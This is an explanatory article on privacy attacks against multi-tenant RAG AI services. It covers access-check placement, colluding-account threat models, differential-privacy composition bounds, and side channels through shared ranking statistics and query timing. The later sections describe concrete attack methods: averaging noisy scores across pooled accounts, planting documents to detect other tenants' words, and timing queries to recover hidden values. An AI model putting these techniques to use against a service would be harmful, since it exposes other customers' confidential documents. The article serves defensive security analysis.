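# Same-tenant, cross-tenant and external attackers on shared AI services: what each can learn and what access control changes

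## Tenants, accounts and the parts of an AI service that customers share

A multi-tenant AI service serves many customer organisations, called tenants, with the same models and servers, because a separate set for each would cost far more. Each tenant's staff upload documents such as contracts, patient records or minutes, and a language model answers their questions from those documents. The provider relies on an access check to keep one tenant's documents out of another tenant's answers. How much an attacker can learn about a tenant's documents depends a good deal on whether that check lets the attacker query them, and also on the shared machinery that the check does not cover.

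The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a query and a language model uses them to answer. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI Assistants and the Anthropic Files API among the services whose tenants share one embedder and one generator but have separate indexes. The embedder turns text into numbers, the generator is the language model, and an index is the searchable store of a tenant's documents. People use the service through accounts, each of which is one set of credentials registered to a tenant. A large tenant may have thousands of accounts.

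Acme and Birch are two invented firms that buy the same service from the same provider. Acme's index includes a memo about a plant it plans to close.

### One query, from login to reply

An Acme employee logs in and asks which plants are closing next year. An identity provider checks the password and issues a token, and the service looks up the employee's tenant. All tenants share the login system, but the record linking this employee to Acme belongs only to Acme. Microsoft's engineering guide *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* recommends passing the user's identity along with the request through every later step, so that the components handling those steps can still identify the user.

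The question and the token go to an orchestrator, the program that coordinates the remaining steps. It passes the question to the embedder, a model that converts a text into a vector (a list of, say, several hundred numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. All tenants share the embedder, which also converted Acme's documents, passage by passage, when Acme uploaded them. *Succeeding at Scale* (2026) describes a variant in which each tenant trains a small adapter, an added set of weights that adjusts only the vectors of that tenant's queries. The indexes stay separate, the tenants still share the base model, and the stored documents don't need to be converted again.

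Then comes the access check. Tenant-level access control confines each account's queries to its own tenant's index. In Burnat's formal model the whole check amounts to one term, t(a):

`Retr(q, a) = TopK( Score(q, D[t(a)]) + noise )`

Here q is the query, a is the account, t(a) is the account's tenant, and D[t(a)] is that tenant's index. The service scores each document in that index by how close its vector is to the query's, adds random noise to the scores, and keeps the K documents with the highest noisy scores (five, for instance). The noise is there for differential privacy, which limits how much one document can change what an observer sees. If t(a) is Acme, the service never scores Birch's documents, and this choice of index is the only part of the formula that keeps the two firms apart.

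Acme's index may share storage with other customers' data. A separate store for each tenant isolates the data well, according to Microsoft, but it costs more to run and does not suit a provider with very many small customers. A multitenant store holds all customers' documents together, and every query must carry a tenant label that restricts the results. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists document labels, separate indexes and a gateway in front of the database as the common ways to enforce this restriction. Labels keep Acme's documents separate only as long as every query carries the right one.

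The orchestrator then combines the chosen passages and the question into a prompt and sends it to the generator. Tenants share the most at this step. Serving software collects prompts from different customers into batches that one GPU processes together. It keeps the intermediate results in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache, and often reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. If the service lets the model run code, the code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose host machine may also be running other customers' sandboxes.

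Providers have a strong economic reason to share models between tenants. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, note that a provider with N tenants and M models needs N × M deployments if every tenant gets its own, but only M if they share. With 200 tenants and three models, that means three deployments instead of 600. They argue that tenants can safely share the generator if only permitted documents enter the prompt. This argument is sound for the contents of the prompt, but it doesn't cover what the model learned in training or timing and cache attacks, which they exclude from their threat model.

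The answer appears on the employee's screen and is usually saved in a conversation history, which belongs to one tenant and often to one person. Arceo and Narsing warn that later turns can draw on this history without a new permission check.

### Where the permission check can sit

Suppose the provider keeps both firms' documents in one store, K is two, and a Birch employee asks about plant closures. By similarity alone, Acme's closure memo scores 0.91, Acme's severance budget 0.88, Birch's note on a warehouse it closed 0.80, and a Birch lease 0.74.

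If the service checks access before scoring, it scores only Birch's two documents and returns both. Deleting Acme's files would not change the result.

If the access check runs after scoring, the two top-scoring documents are both Acme's, and the check removes them. The Birch employee gets an empty result, although Birch had two usable documents. The employee sees none of Acme's text, but the empty result is a hint that another customer has written about plant closures.

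If the check comes after generation, the model has already used Acme's memo and budget to write its answer, so a filter has to detect Acme's secrets even where the model has reworded them.

Ranking without a permission check offers no protection, because it measures only relevance. Arceo and Narsing created three artificial tenants with 100 documents each and ran 300 probes in which a user of one tenant looked for another tenant's documents. Without a check, 98 to 100% of the probes returned at least one passage from another tenant. Adding a check reduced this to zero and took about 19 milliseconds, in a process where the model takes seconds. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for assistants with long-term memory. Retrieval without permissions put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts, while a check before ranking kept all of them out and found as much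 permitted material as filtering after ranking.

Filtering after scoring is nevertheless popular, and the documentation for OpenFGA, a system for managing permissions, calls it "the most common approach". A single index over everything is compact and simple to build. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) compares it with keeping a separate index for each role inside an organisation, which means storing a document once for every role that may read it. Tenants seldom have documents in common, so the main burden of separate tenant indexes is maintaining many stores rather than storing copies. However, a single index takes more work to search. If a user may read one vector in ten, Han and colleagues estimate that the search must examine ten times as many candidates to find the same results.

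A service that filters passages by tenant after searching will miss relevant ones if the search fetches too few candidates. When Arceo and Narsing filtered after a search that fetched five times as many candidates as it needed, they found all the relevant passages in a store of 100 but only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000. No passage from another tenant got through in either case. Some databases can avoid missing relevant passages by applying the tenant label during the search.

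There is also a security objection, which is harder to fix. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, show that documents a user is not allowed to see can affect both how long the user's query takes and the scores of the documents the user is allowed to see. For example, text search engines often weight a word by its rarity across the whole store, so an Acme document that contains the word can lower the score of a Birch document that also contains it. It follows that documents a user is not allowed to see should have no effect on what that user's searches return, a rule given in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

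*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, also ranks late checks as riskier than early ones. It cites a test by Namboothiri in which filtering passages only after fetching them exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. This figure presumably counts any unauthorised passage that entered the pipeline, because a filter that runs before the orchestrator builds the prompt should still keep such passages from the model.

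A check after generation is weaker than either, because by then the forbidden text is already in the prompt. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) says that a language model has no built-in notion of who is asking. It gives the example of a model that correctly gives a medical summary to a clinician but then fails to withhold it from an office clerk. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it receives. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) takes the same position and extends it to groups. In its example, Bob emails Alice and copies Charlie, and the system should check the permissions of all three before any retrieved text reaches the model.

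### Three attackers

Suppose an attacker who wants to find out what is in Acme's index controls ten accounts and pools everything they receive. Such a set of accounts, of any size k, is a coalition. What the coalition can learn depends on whose index its accounts may query and which components they share with Acme.

| Attacker | The ten accounts | Index they may query | Components they share with Acme |
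|---|---|---|---|
| Same-tenant | Acme staff accounts | Acme's | All of them, the index included |
| Cross-tenant | Birch staff accounts | Birch's | Embedder and generator; also caches, GPUs and sandbox hosts wherever the provider runs both firms' work together |
| External | Accounts bought from a reseller | Whatever index comes with the account, but not Acme's | The same as Birch while the accounts are active; with no account at all, only the public front end |

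A same-tenant attacker may be hard to recognize because its accounts are allowed to query the index, though not to read everything in it. In Microsoft's example of a healthcare tenant, patients may see their own records, finance staff may see financial data, and a clinical auditor may see all patients' data. Tenant-level access control doesn't enforce these rules, so the tenant needs further filters. A service may also add noise to its rankings so that no single account can identify a single document. If ten Acme accounts work together to get around these protections, the victims are other people at Acme.

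Birch and the reseller's customer have much the same technical reach. Neither is allowed to query Acme's index, and both can run work on hardware that Acme uses. They differ in their standing with the provider, since Birch has a contract, a steady workload and a known identity, whereas the external attacker can abandon an account and buy another. The classification depends on what the account can reach, however the attacker got it. If one of the ten resold accounts is a stolen Acme login, its holder is a same-tenant attacker.

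Other classifications leave out tenancy. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) sorts adversaries into four types by their access to the model's internals and their prior knowledge of the data. An Acme employee and a Birch employee who can only type questions and have no prior knowledge of the documents would be the same type, even though the access check lets only the Acme employee into Acme's index.

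### What the attacker is after, and why ten accounts

Membership inference means deciding from a system's outputs whether a given document is in its data. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the knowledge base. The attacker sends a query, sees the answer and the document, and guesses where the document came from. The system leaks information if the attacker is right noticeably more than half the time. Even that single bit can matter, because a patient's record in a clinic's index shows that the clinic treated the patient. Someone with an alleged copy of Acme's closure memo could use the same method to check whether it is genuine.

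Researchers usually grade such attacks by AUC. The attack scores each case by how likely the document is to be in the index. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the document in the index scores higher than one without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1; an AUC of 0.6 means the attack orders 60 pairs out of 100 correctly. Burnat names a second measure, the number of queries an attacker needs to reach a given confidence at a fixed false-alarm rate.

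Document extraction goes further and recovers the text itself. An attacker may get the model to repeat the passages it has retrieved. *Protection Is Not One Event* distinguishes this from reconstruction outside the answer, in which someone who has obtained the stored vectors runs a decoder that turns them back into words. Encrypting the vectors blocks the decoder but does not stop the model from quoting a passage to whoever asks.

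Attacks through the query box often need many queries. Providers give each account a rate limit and, in services that add noise for privacy, a budget that caps how much its results may reveal over a set period. A second account gives the attacker another allowance of both. At 10,000 queries per account, the number Burnat uses in the main experiment, ten accounts can send 100,000, and averaging more results reduces noise that varies from query to query. Each account stays within its limits and, on its own, is less noticeable to the provider. The attacker combines the replies outside the service, where the provider cannot observe it. In Burnat's analysis, ten accounts that query one index are equivalent to a single analyst with ten times the allowance.

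The equivalence holds only if the queries reach the same index. Ten Acme accounts send their 100,000 queries to the index that contains the closure memo, but ten Birch accounts send theirs to Birch's index, so averaging the results reveals nothing about Acme. The extra accounts do give Birch more opportunities to probe the caches, GPUs and sandbox hosts that both firms use.

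## Formal analysis of many accounts querying one index

When several accounts pool noisy answers from one index, the noise protects each document less, and Burnat calculates how much less. In normal operation, only same-tenant accounts can pool answers this way. In this example, the accounts belong to Acme employees who want to know whether the index contains the closure memo.

### What differential privacy promises

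Differential privacy compares two indexes, D and D′, that differ in one document. D might contain the closure memo, and D′ some other document in its place. A service is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

`Pr[output is in S, given D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output is in S, given D′] + δ`

If ε and δ were both zero, the two indexes would give every output with the same probability, and the output would reveal nothing about the memo. At ε = 1, the memo can make an output up to 2.7 times as likely. The small number δ, one in a million in Burnat's examples, allows for rare outputs that exceed this limit.

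Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that the definition amounts to a limit on guessing. If we ignore δ, a player in the membership game can guess right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10, so the guarantee at ε = 10 rules out almost nothing. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, compares five private RAG designs. Three of them use ε = 10 as their main setting, and Zhang found no justification for that value based on real deployments.

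### How noise on the scores gives the guarantee

In Burnat's retrieval formula, the service adds separately drawn Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each score, then picks the top K. This selection leaks no more than the noisy scores do, because it uses only those scores. If the service picked the K best documents first and added noise afterwards, the selection would reveal whether the memo was among them.

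The amount of noise the service needs depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one document can change the scores. Burnat sets Δ to 1. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds the same kind of noise to similarity scores but lets them range from −1 to 1. Replacing one document could then change a score by 2, so the same guarantee would need twice the noise.

The provider makes its promise per account and per audit window, a fixed period in which an account may send up to n queries. It therefore has to spread the account's ε and δ over those queries:

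`ε_q = ε / √(2n · ln(1/δ))` and `δ_q = δ / n`

With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, each query may have an ε of only 0.0019.

### From k accounts to one analyst

A coalition of k accounts that each make n queries to one index is equivalent to a single analyst making kn queries, because the noise does not depend on which account asked. This holds even if one member chooses a query after hearing about another's results, because a single analyst could also use earlier results to choose later queries.

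The rest of the proof is a composition theorem, a rule for adding up privacy costs. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved that m mechanisms with parameters (ε₀, δ₀) together satisfy (ε′, mδ₀ + δ′)-differential privacy, where

`ε′ = √(2m · ln(1/δ′)) · ε₀ + m · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1)`

Burnat puts in kn for m, ε_q for ε₀ and δ for δ′. The number of queries per account cancels out, since the provider has already allowed for it, and the result is

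`joint ε ≤ √k · ε + k · ε² / ln(1/δ)`

The joint δ rises to (k + 1)δ, which is 11 in a million for ten accounts.

Burnat presents the growth rate as standard theory and its application to RAG accounts as new. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, studied a harder case, in which an adversary alternates between several mechanisms that each answer a series of queries. Colluding accounts do this whenever they take turns. Burnat's proof avoids the difficulty by treating each query as a separate mechanism.

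The square root comes from cancellation. Each noisy answer is slightly more likely with the memo in the index or slightly more likely without it, and the logarithm of this ratio is the answer's privacy loss. With Gaussian noise, the total loss over all the pooled answers follows a bell curve with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ, where

`μ = √(kn) · Δ / σ`

If a provider adds just enough noise to give each account ε = 1, the spread μ is 0.24 for one account and 0.75 for ten. It grows only by √10 because answers that point towards the memo partly cancel answers that point away from it. The mean grows tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.28, but is still smaller than the spread. The spread accounts for the √k term in the formula and the mean for the residual term.

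Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use μ as the measure of privacy. *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) sets out the rule that values of μ combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For k equal accounts the √k rule is therefore exact, and the residual appears only when μ is converted back to ε and δ.

### Why the joint ε is neither ε nor k times ε

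If ten accounts each have ε = 1, their joint ε is above 1 even when none exceeds its budget, because each guarantee covers only what one account receives. The accounts receive independently noisy versions of the same score, which together are more precise than any one of them.

Multiplying by k never underestimates the combined privacy loss. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) traces this rule to the original 2006 paper on differential privacy, which stated it for one kind of noise. For Gaussian noise, the rule overestimates the loss, which would be that high only if all ten accounts received their most revealing answers at once.

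For other mechanisms, the joint ε of k accounts can be almost exactly k times ε. Suppose each account gets a yes-or-no answer about the memo that is correct 73% of the time, which is as accurate as ε = 1 allows. If the memo is in the index, all ten accounts get a yes 4.4% of the time. If it is not, this happens twice in a million. The ratio is e^10, and 4.4% is far too large for a tiny δ to cover. If all we know about ten accounts is that each has ε = 1, the exact formula of Kairouz and colleagues gives a joint ε just below 10. For 100 such guarantees, Zhang puts the exact figure at about 83.5, compared with a maximum of 100. At ε = 2, the figure is 199.6 out of a possible 200.

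The √k formula can give a worse bound than multiplying by k when it is applied to whole accounts. For ten accounts with ε = 1, it gives about 34 instead of 10, because the term with e^ε₀ − 1 is no longer small. Burnat gets a useful result only by applying the formula to single queries, whose ε is tiny. The theorem therefore helps only services that build each account's guarantee from many separately noised queries. A provider that knows only the total ε for each account has to multiply it by k.

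### The averaging attack

Burnat also gives an attack showing that a better proof could not remove the √k growth. The attacker sends a probe with the same vector as the target document, for instance by pasting in an alleged copy of the memo. If the memo is in the index, its true score is 1. In Burnat's construction, the document that would otherwise take its place scores 0.

Every account sends this probe n times, and the attacker averages all kn noisy scores. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/√(kn), so a hundred times as many scores make it ten times smaller. The attacker guesses that the memo is present if the average is above one half. This guess is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

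This attack matches the upper bound's growth in k but not its constants. It assumes the attacker can see the noisy scores. Burnat acknowledges that an attacker who sees only the top K documents learns no more than one who sees the scores, and may learn much less. The attack also assumes a gap of 1 between the two possible scores, which favors the attacker. Burnat takes 0.1 as a realistic gap in production, which cuts the attacker's signal to a tenth.

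### Ten and fifty accounts

Burnat's headline figures are a joint ε of 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for fifty, when each account has ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. These are the leading terms, √10 and √50, and omit a residual of 0.7 for ten accounts and 3.6 for fifty.

| Accounts | Leading term | Leading term plus residual | With the Rényi residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.89 | 3.34 |
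| 50 | 7.07 | 10.69 | 7.98 |

The last column comes from a second proof, which reduces the residual to a quarter. It uses Rényi differential privacy, a way of tracking privacy loss that suits Gaussian noise and lets losses be added without loosening the bound. Part of the difference comes from rounding in the first proof, which replaces e^x − 1 by 2x where x would be nearly exact.

Burnat justifies dropping the residual for coalitions of k accounts where √k · ε is at most 1, and calls this the range where the bound is useful in practice. When ε = 1, only a single account meets that condition. Both headline examples fall outside the range, and for fifty accounts the dropped residual is half as large as the published figure.

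There is a larger discrepancy in the amount of noise. The construction behind the attack uses

`σ = Δ · √(2n · ln(1/δ) · 2 · ln(1.25/δ_q)) / ε`

For n = 10,000 this gives a standard deviation of 3,584. The Rényi proof leaves out the last factor under the root and needs only 526. Neither is the minimum. Zhang and He (2023), in *DProvDB*, state the exact condition for Gaussian noise, which for the pooled answers becomes

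`Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ) ≤ δ`

By this condition, noise of about 422 is enough to give one account ε = 1. Burnat's construction uses 8.5 times as much. Most of the excess comes from converting each query's noise into its own ε_q and δ_q, where δ_q is one in ten billion. The rest comes from the composition formula, which is known to overestimate ε. In an example in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), it gives an ε 30 to 40% above the optimum.

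The headline figures mean different things in practice depending on the amount of noise. The next table applies the exact condition, at δ = 10⁻⁶, to both amounts and shows how often the averaging attack guesses right when the score gap is 1.

| Accounts | Joint ε, noise 3,584 | Correct guesses | Joint ε, noise 422 | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 50.6% | 1.0 | 54.7% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 51.8% | 3.5 | 64.6% |
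| 50 | 0.82 | 53.9% | 8.9 | 79.9% |

With the noise in Burnat's own construction, ten accounts together stay well below the ε = 1 that the provider promised to each of them, and it would take 72 accounts to reach it. A provider that adds only the minimum noise is much more exposed, and the headline figures are slightly too low for it. The √k growth holds in both cases, but the figure of ε = 3.16 for ten accounts applies only to a provider whose noise is close to the minimum.

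Even then, the attack succeeds much less often than the bound allows. A joint ε of 3.16 would allow correct guesses up to 96% of the time, whereas the attack is correct 65% of the time at the minimum noise. Differential privacy limits the best possible attacker against the worst pair of indexes, and an actual attacker usually does less well.

### What the noise does to retrieval

Noise of 3,584 would make the service useless, because the true scores differ by at most 1. Suppose an Acme employee asks about plant closures, and the memo scores 0.91 while the canteen menu scores 0.10. After the noise is added, the memo would rank above the menu 50.006% of the time. In an index of 1,000 documents with K = 5, the memo would appear in about one result list in 200, whatever the employee asked. Burnat mentions that the calibrated noise is in the thousands, but only to explain why the attack's signal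 is faint.

Calibrating the noise better doesn't make the design work. At the minimum noise of 422, the memo ranks above the menu 50.05% of the time. Cutting the allowance from 10,000 queries to one lowers the minimum noise to about 4.2, still four times the whole range of the scores, and the memo then ranks above the menu 55% of the time. Noise of 0.05 would nearly always keep the memo above a document that scores 0.74, but a single query at that level has an ε of nearly 300.

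Protecting against coalitions requires even more noise. To hold ten accounts to a joint ε of 1, the provider has to divide each account's ε by √10, which raises the minimum noise from 422 to about 1,340.

Differential privacy conflicts with the purpose of retrieval. A search for the closure memo should give a different result when the memo exists, but differential privacy requires the result to be nearly the same. Other private RAG designs deal with this by answering from what several documents have in common. In one design that Zhang describes, the service splits the retrieved documents into groups, runs the language model on each group and chooses the next word by a noisy vote across the groups. This process keeps facts that appear in many documents but probably loses a fact found only in the memo. The version with the best-known results beats a model without retrieval mostly when ε is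 10 or more per answer. At ε = 10 per answer, the standard bound on the joint ε for ten accounts asking ten questions each is 1,000.

*Private-RAG* (2025) gives each document its own budget instead of counting by account. A query uses up some of that budget only if the document is relevant enough to pass a threshold, and the service stops retrieving the document once its budget is gone. A coalition of any size therefore faces the same cap as one user. The drawback is that popular documents become unavailable. With a budget for one use, a document relevant to a quarter of all queries has, by Zhang's calculation, an even chance of being gone in fewer than three queries. Ten colluding employees could also deliberately use up a document's budget to hide it from everyone else at Acme.

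A service can instead generate a set of artificial documents once, with noise, and answer every query from them. The joint ε then stays constant regardless of the number of accounts, but no user can get details that the artificial documents do not preserve.

### Fresh noise and a fixed window

The averaging attack depends on new noise in every answer, which Burnat lists as an assumption. If the service stored its first noisy answer and returned it whenever the same probe was sent again, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating the probe. Zhang and He use this idea for ordinary databases. Their system makes one noisy summary of the data and gives each analyst a copy with further noise added. Even if all the analysts collude, they learn no more than the summary reveals, so a system can be built to make pooling answers almost useless.

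This would be hard to apply to RAG. Zhang and He's summaries are tables of counts that the administrator can define in advance, but RAG users can type any query. An attacker could reword the probe slightly, and the service would treat it as a new query and draw new noise.

Using the same noise for different queries would be worse than using fresh noise. When two different probes receive the same noise, the attacker can subtract one noisy score from the other, which cancels the noise and leaves the exact difference between the true scores. Burnat argues that the upper bound still holds if colluding accounts share their noise, which is true if they all repeat one probe, but not in general.

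The other assumption is that the attack stays within one audit window. Each account's budget resets in the next window, but the memo is still in the index and the attacker still has the old answers. In the √k formula, another window has the same effect as another account. One employee who probes for the memo through 52 weekly windows can reach about √52, or 7.2, times the advertised ε.

The guarantee covers one entry in the index, but a service that splits documents into passages may store the memo as several entries. With Gaussian noise on scores, storing the memo as five passages raises the effective ε by a factor of about √5. If nothing is known about the mechanism, the factor is the number of entries. In Zhang's example, a patient has twenty records in a system with ε = 10 per record, so the general bound for that patient is 200.

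### Live services, and insiders where there is no noise

Burnat does not claim that all services with this shared design, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, advertise such a guarantee. The privacy budgets published by two large cloud companies apply instead to database queries that return totals or averages.

These budgets do show that per-account counting and periodic resets exist in practice. According to *Working with privacy budgets*, Snowflake tallies each customer account's privacy loss separately and resets the tally weekly by default. A Snowflake account is a whole customer environment with many users, so colleagues can share one budget, while two colluding customers have separate budgets. AWS offers a monthly refresh and warns that refreshing allows "arbitrary amounts of information to be revealed" about rows that analysts query again after each refresh.

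Noise works much better for totals than for document search. Adding or subtracting a few people hardly changes a count of thousands. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, which announces a public registry of differential privacy deployments, opens with Apple finding popular emojis and Google reporting how busy a restaurant is, both of which use totals.

Zhang proves that a RAG service that shows its sources cannot give a meaningful guarantee. If the memo is not in the index, the service displays its text with probability zero. The definition then requires that, when the memo is in the index, the service displays it with probability at most δ, however large ε is. With δ = 10⁻⁶, an employee who asks for the memo would see it at most once in a million attempts on average. Burnat's guarantee avoids this problem only because it covers which positions in the index the service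 selects, and not the text stored there or the answer that the language model writes from it.

The √k result does not apply to an insider at a service without noise. When one account sends one query, the memo is either among the top K or not, so no finite ε describes the leak and averaging is pointless. The insider still has to tell from a written answer which documents the model used, and simple attacks do this only moderately well. More accounts still help the insider get around rate limits and avoid notice, and they combine permissions. If one employee may read the finance folder and another the personnel folder, together they can search both, and the service has no rule to stop them from comparing what they find.

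## What the access control assumption does to each attacker

The √k result applies only to queries that reach the index holding the memo. Burnat calls this assumption same-index access. It means the tenant check has failed, so the service scores an attacker's queries against the victim's index. A misconfigured router or a shared index that covers too many tenants could cause this. The table below adapts Burnat's summary of what k accounts can learn about Acme's index.

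| Attacker | Burnat's condition on the accounts | Joint ε if the tenant check works | Joint ε if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-tenant | All belong to Acme | about √k · ε | about √k · ε |
| Cross-tenant | Some belong to other tenants | 0 | about √k · ε |
| External | None belongs to Acme | 0 | about √k · ε |

### Why outsiders get nothing or everything

In the retrieval formula, the service scores a query from account a against D[t(a)], which for a Birch account is Birch's index. If Acme deletes the closure memo, nothing in the formula changes for Birch, so ε and δ are both zero. The attacker's AUC is 0.5 however many Birch accounts the attacker has.

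If the check fails, D[t(a)] becomes Acme's index. The noise does not depend on who holds the account, so Birch's results have the same distribution as those of an Acme employee who sends the same queries, and the proof for insiders applies unchanged. The figure for insiders is the same in both columns because they pass the tenant check anyway.

The last column assumes that the service still adds noise when the tenant check fails. A fault that bypasses both the tenant check and the noise step would let an outsider learn more than an insider. Many services also show the passages they retrieve, so an outsider whose query reaches Acme's index in such a service may see the memo itself without having to infer that it exists.

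### Coalitions with a few insiders

Burnat counts a coalition as cross-tenant if some of its accounts lie outside the victim tenant. A coalition of nine Birch accounts and one Acme account meets this condition, so the table gives zero for it when the check works. That is wrong, because the Acme account alone can leak ε. Burnat describes the cross-tenant attacker as "a malicious bystander tenant", so the definition was probably meant to cover only coalitions without any Acme accounts.

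Counting queries gives the correct figure. Let m be the number of the coalition's queries that the service scores against Acme's index, and n the allowance of one account. The leading term is then

`joint ε ≈ ε · √(m / n)`

If j of the k accounts belong to insiders, m is jn and the joint ε is about √j · ε, even when the check works. The other accounts would get the same results with or without the memo, so pooling their results adds no information about it.

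One of Burnat's experiments supports this, although it had another purpose. Twenty accounts, each with ε = 4, attacked one index. The number that probed for the target document varied, and the rest sent unrelated probes. The AUC was 0.638 when all twenty probed for the target, 0.593 when ten did and 0.580 when five did. The √j rule predicts about 0.60 for ten accounts and 0.57 for five.

### A check that fails some of the time

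In Burnat's model, the access control check either works completely or fails completely. The same count extends to partial failure, which Burnat does not analyse. If a share p of the coalition's queries reaches Acme's index, then m = pkn and the joint ε is about √(pk) · ε. For example, a hundred outside accounts can send a million queries. If the check fails for 1% of them, 10,000 reach Acme's index, as many as one insider is allowed to send.

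| Coalition (ε = 1 and 10,000 queries per account) | Queries scored against Acme's index | Joint ε, leading term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Acme accounts | 100,000 | 3.16 |
| 3 Acme and 7 Birch accounts, check works | 30,000 | 1.73 |
| 10 Birch accounts, check works | 0 | 0 |
| 10 Birch accounts, check fails | 100,000 | 3.16 |
| 100 resold accounts, check fails for 1% of queries | 10,000 | 1.00 |

The last row assumes that the attacker can tell which queries reached an index other than its own. It often can, because those queries return passages it does not recognise. If it can't tell, it has to average all million scores, and the 99% with no signal dilute the rest. The joint ε then falls to about p√k · ε, or 0.1 in this example, and it would take 10,000 outside accounts to match one insider.

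Real failures are seldom spread evenly. A wrong entry in a routing table can send all of one customer's queries to Acme's index while every other customer's queries go to the right place. If a programmer forgets the tenant filter in one search function, every query through that function goes unfiltered, and an attacker who notices can send all its queries that way. If labels are missing from 1% of Acme's documents, the memo is open either to every customer or to none. A provider that measures a 1% failure rate across all traffic can't use that figure for p, because p will be zero for most coalitions and one for a few. A hundred accounts that all benefit from such a fault reach a joint ε of 10.

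### What zero leaves out

Like the √k result, Burnat's zero result covers only the retrieval step, not the model's answers or leaks through caches and GPUs. Within that step, cross-tenant and external attackers both get zero if the access check works and √k · ε if it fails. Birch's steady workload on Acme's hardware does not affect the formula, so any difference between Birch and the holder of a resold account must come from other components.

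For the value to be zero, the scores of Birch's own documents must also not depend on Acme's documents. Plain vector search with a fixed embedder meets this condition, because each score depends only on the query's vector and one document's vector. Keyword search over a shared index does not meet it, and some RAG systems combine keyword search with vector search.

### Leaks through shared ranking statistics

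Wang, Grubbs and colleagues (2017), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, used keyword search to learn about other customers' documents while the access check worked as designed. Search engines give rare words more weight. In the simplest version,

`weight = 1 + log( N / (df + 1) )`

where N is the number of documents in the shared index and df is the number that contain the word.

Suppose Acme's closure memo contains the code name Larkspur. A Birch attacker uploads a document containing only that name and a long random string, then searches for each separately. If no other document contained the name, both searches would give the Birch document the same score. Because the memo contains it, the name's df is 2 instead of 1, and the search for Larkspur gives a score 0.41 lower than the search for the random string (with natural logarithms), whatever the size of the index. The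 attacker can see this difference even though the service never shows Birch an Acme document.

Wang and colleagues found this leak in their own installations of Elasticsearch and MySQL, two widely used systems, and in five hosted search services. They then attacked three live services, using only victim accounts they had created. On GitHub, a score fell from 9.04 to 8.84 when a second document contained the term, a much larger change than the random variation between searches.

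Large services split their index into shards, and the leak exists only between documents on the same shard, so a customer is exposed only to other customers whose documents share its shard. An attacker can get around this limit by placing a document on every shard. On GitHub, this took 104 hours with one account and found 191 shards. In 50 trials, the researchers planted 50 random terms in a victim's document and tested for them along with 50 control terms. They detected every planted term and had no false positives.

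The method works poorly for short or common words. Nearly every string of four or five characters already occurred in somebody's files on GitHub, whereas random strings of eleven or more did not. For a long enough term, the attack can also estimate how many documents contain it. With up to 999 such documents, the estimates were off by fewer than three on average.

Additional accounts help outsiders here, even though the access check works. GitHub allowed 5,000 searches per hour, so one account could test 120,000 guesses a day on one shard. Wang and colleagues say that one account could find a credit card number with a million possibilities left for the missing digits in under a day, but at their own rate, testing all million would take more than eight days. Nine accounts could divide up the guesses and finish in a day. Free accounts were enough, because GitHub kept public and private files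 in the same indexes, so an external attacker could do as much as a paying customer.

An attacker can learn whether another customer's documents contain a word even if the service hides its scores. The attacker puts the word in one document and a random string in another, then searches for both at once. If another customer's document contains the word, the word's weight falls and the two results change places. This attack worked on GitHub's website, which shows no scores. It failed on Orchestrate.io, a database service whose ranking also depended on the order of the words in the query.

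*Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a related leak in a memory system for AI agents. The system ranked every agent's memories by keyword and by vector, merged the two rankings, and only then removed the memories the requesting agent was not allowed to see. The order of one agent's results therefore depended on other agents' private memories. The repair removes those memories before the merge and renumbers the rest. Keyword scores still depend on word frequencies across all agents. *Entity-Collision* treats this as harmless because the merge uses only ranks. The attack on GitHub's rankings suggests that the scores can still leak information, at least if a query can match either of two words, because a change in word frequencies can then reorder an agent's own results.

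Wang and colleagues could only test words they had already thought of. Espiritu and Cash removed this limit in 2026. In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, they recovered hidden words letter by letter, using queries that complete a partial word. In some cases they recovered short sequences from which an attacker can piece together approximate text. They also attacked PostgreSQL, a database in which Wang and colleagues had not found the ranking leak. PostgreSQL may run a simple comparison before it checks row permissions, and the permission check takes extra time when hidden rows match. An attacker can therefore time a query to learn whether any hidden value lies in a range, then halve the range and repeat. Finding a nine-digit number takes about 30 different queries instead of up to a billion guesses, although each must be timed repeatedly.

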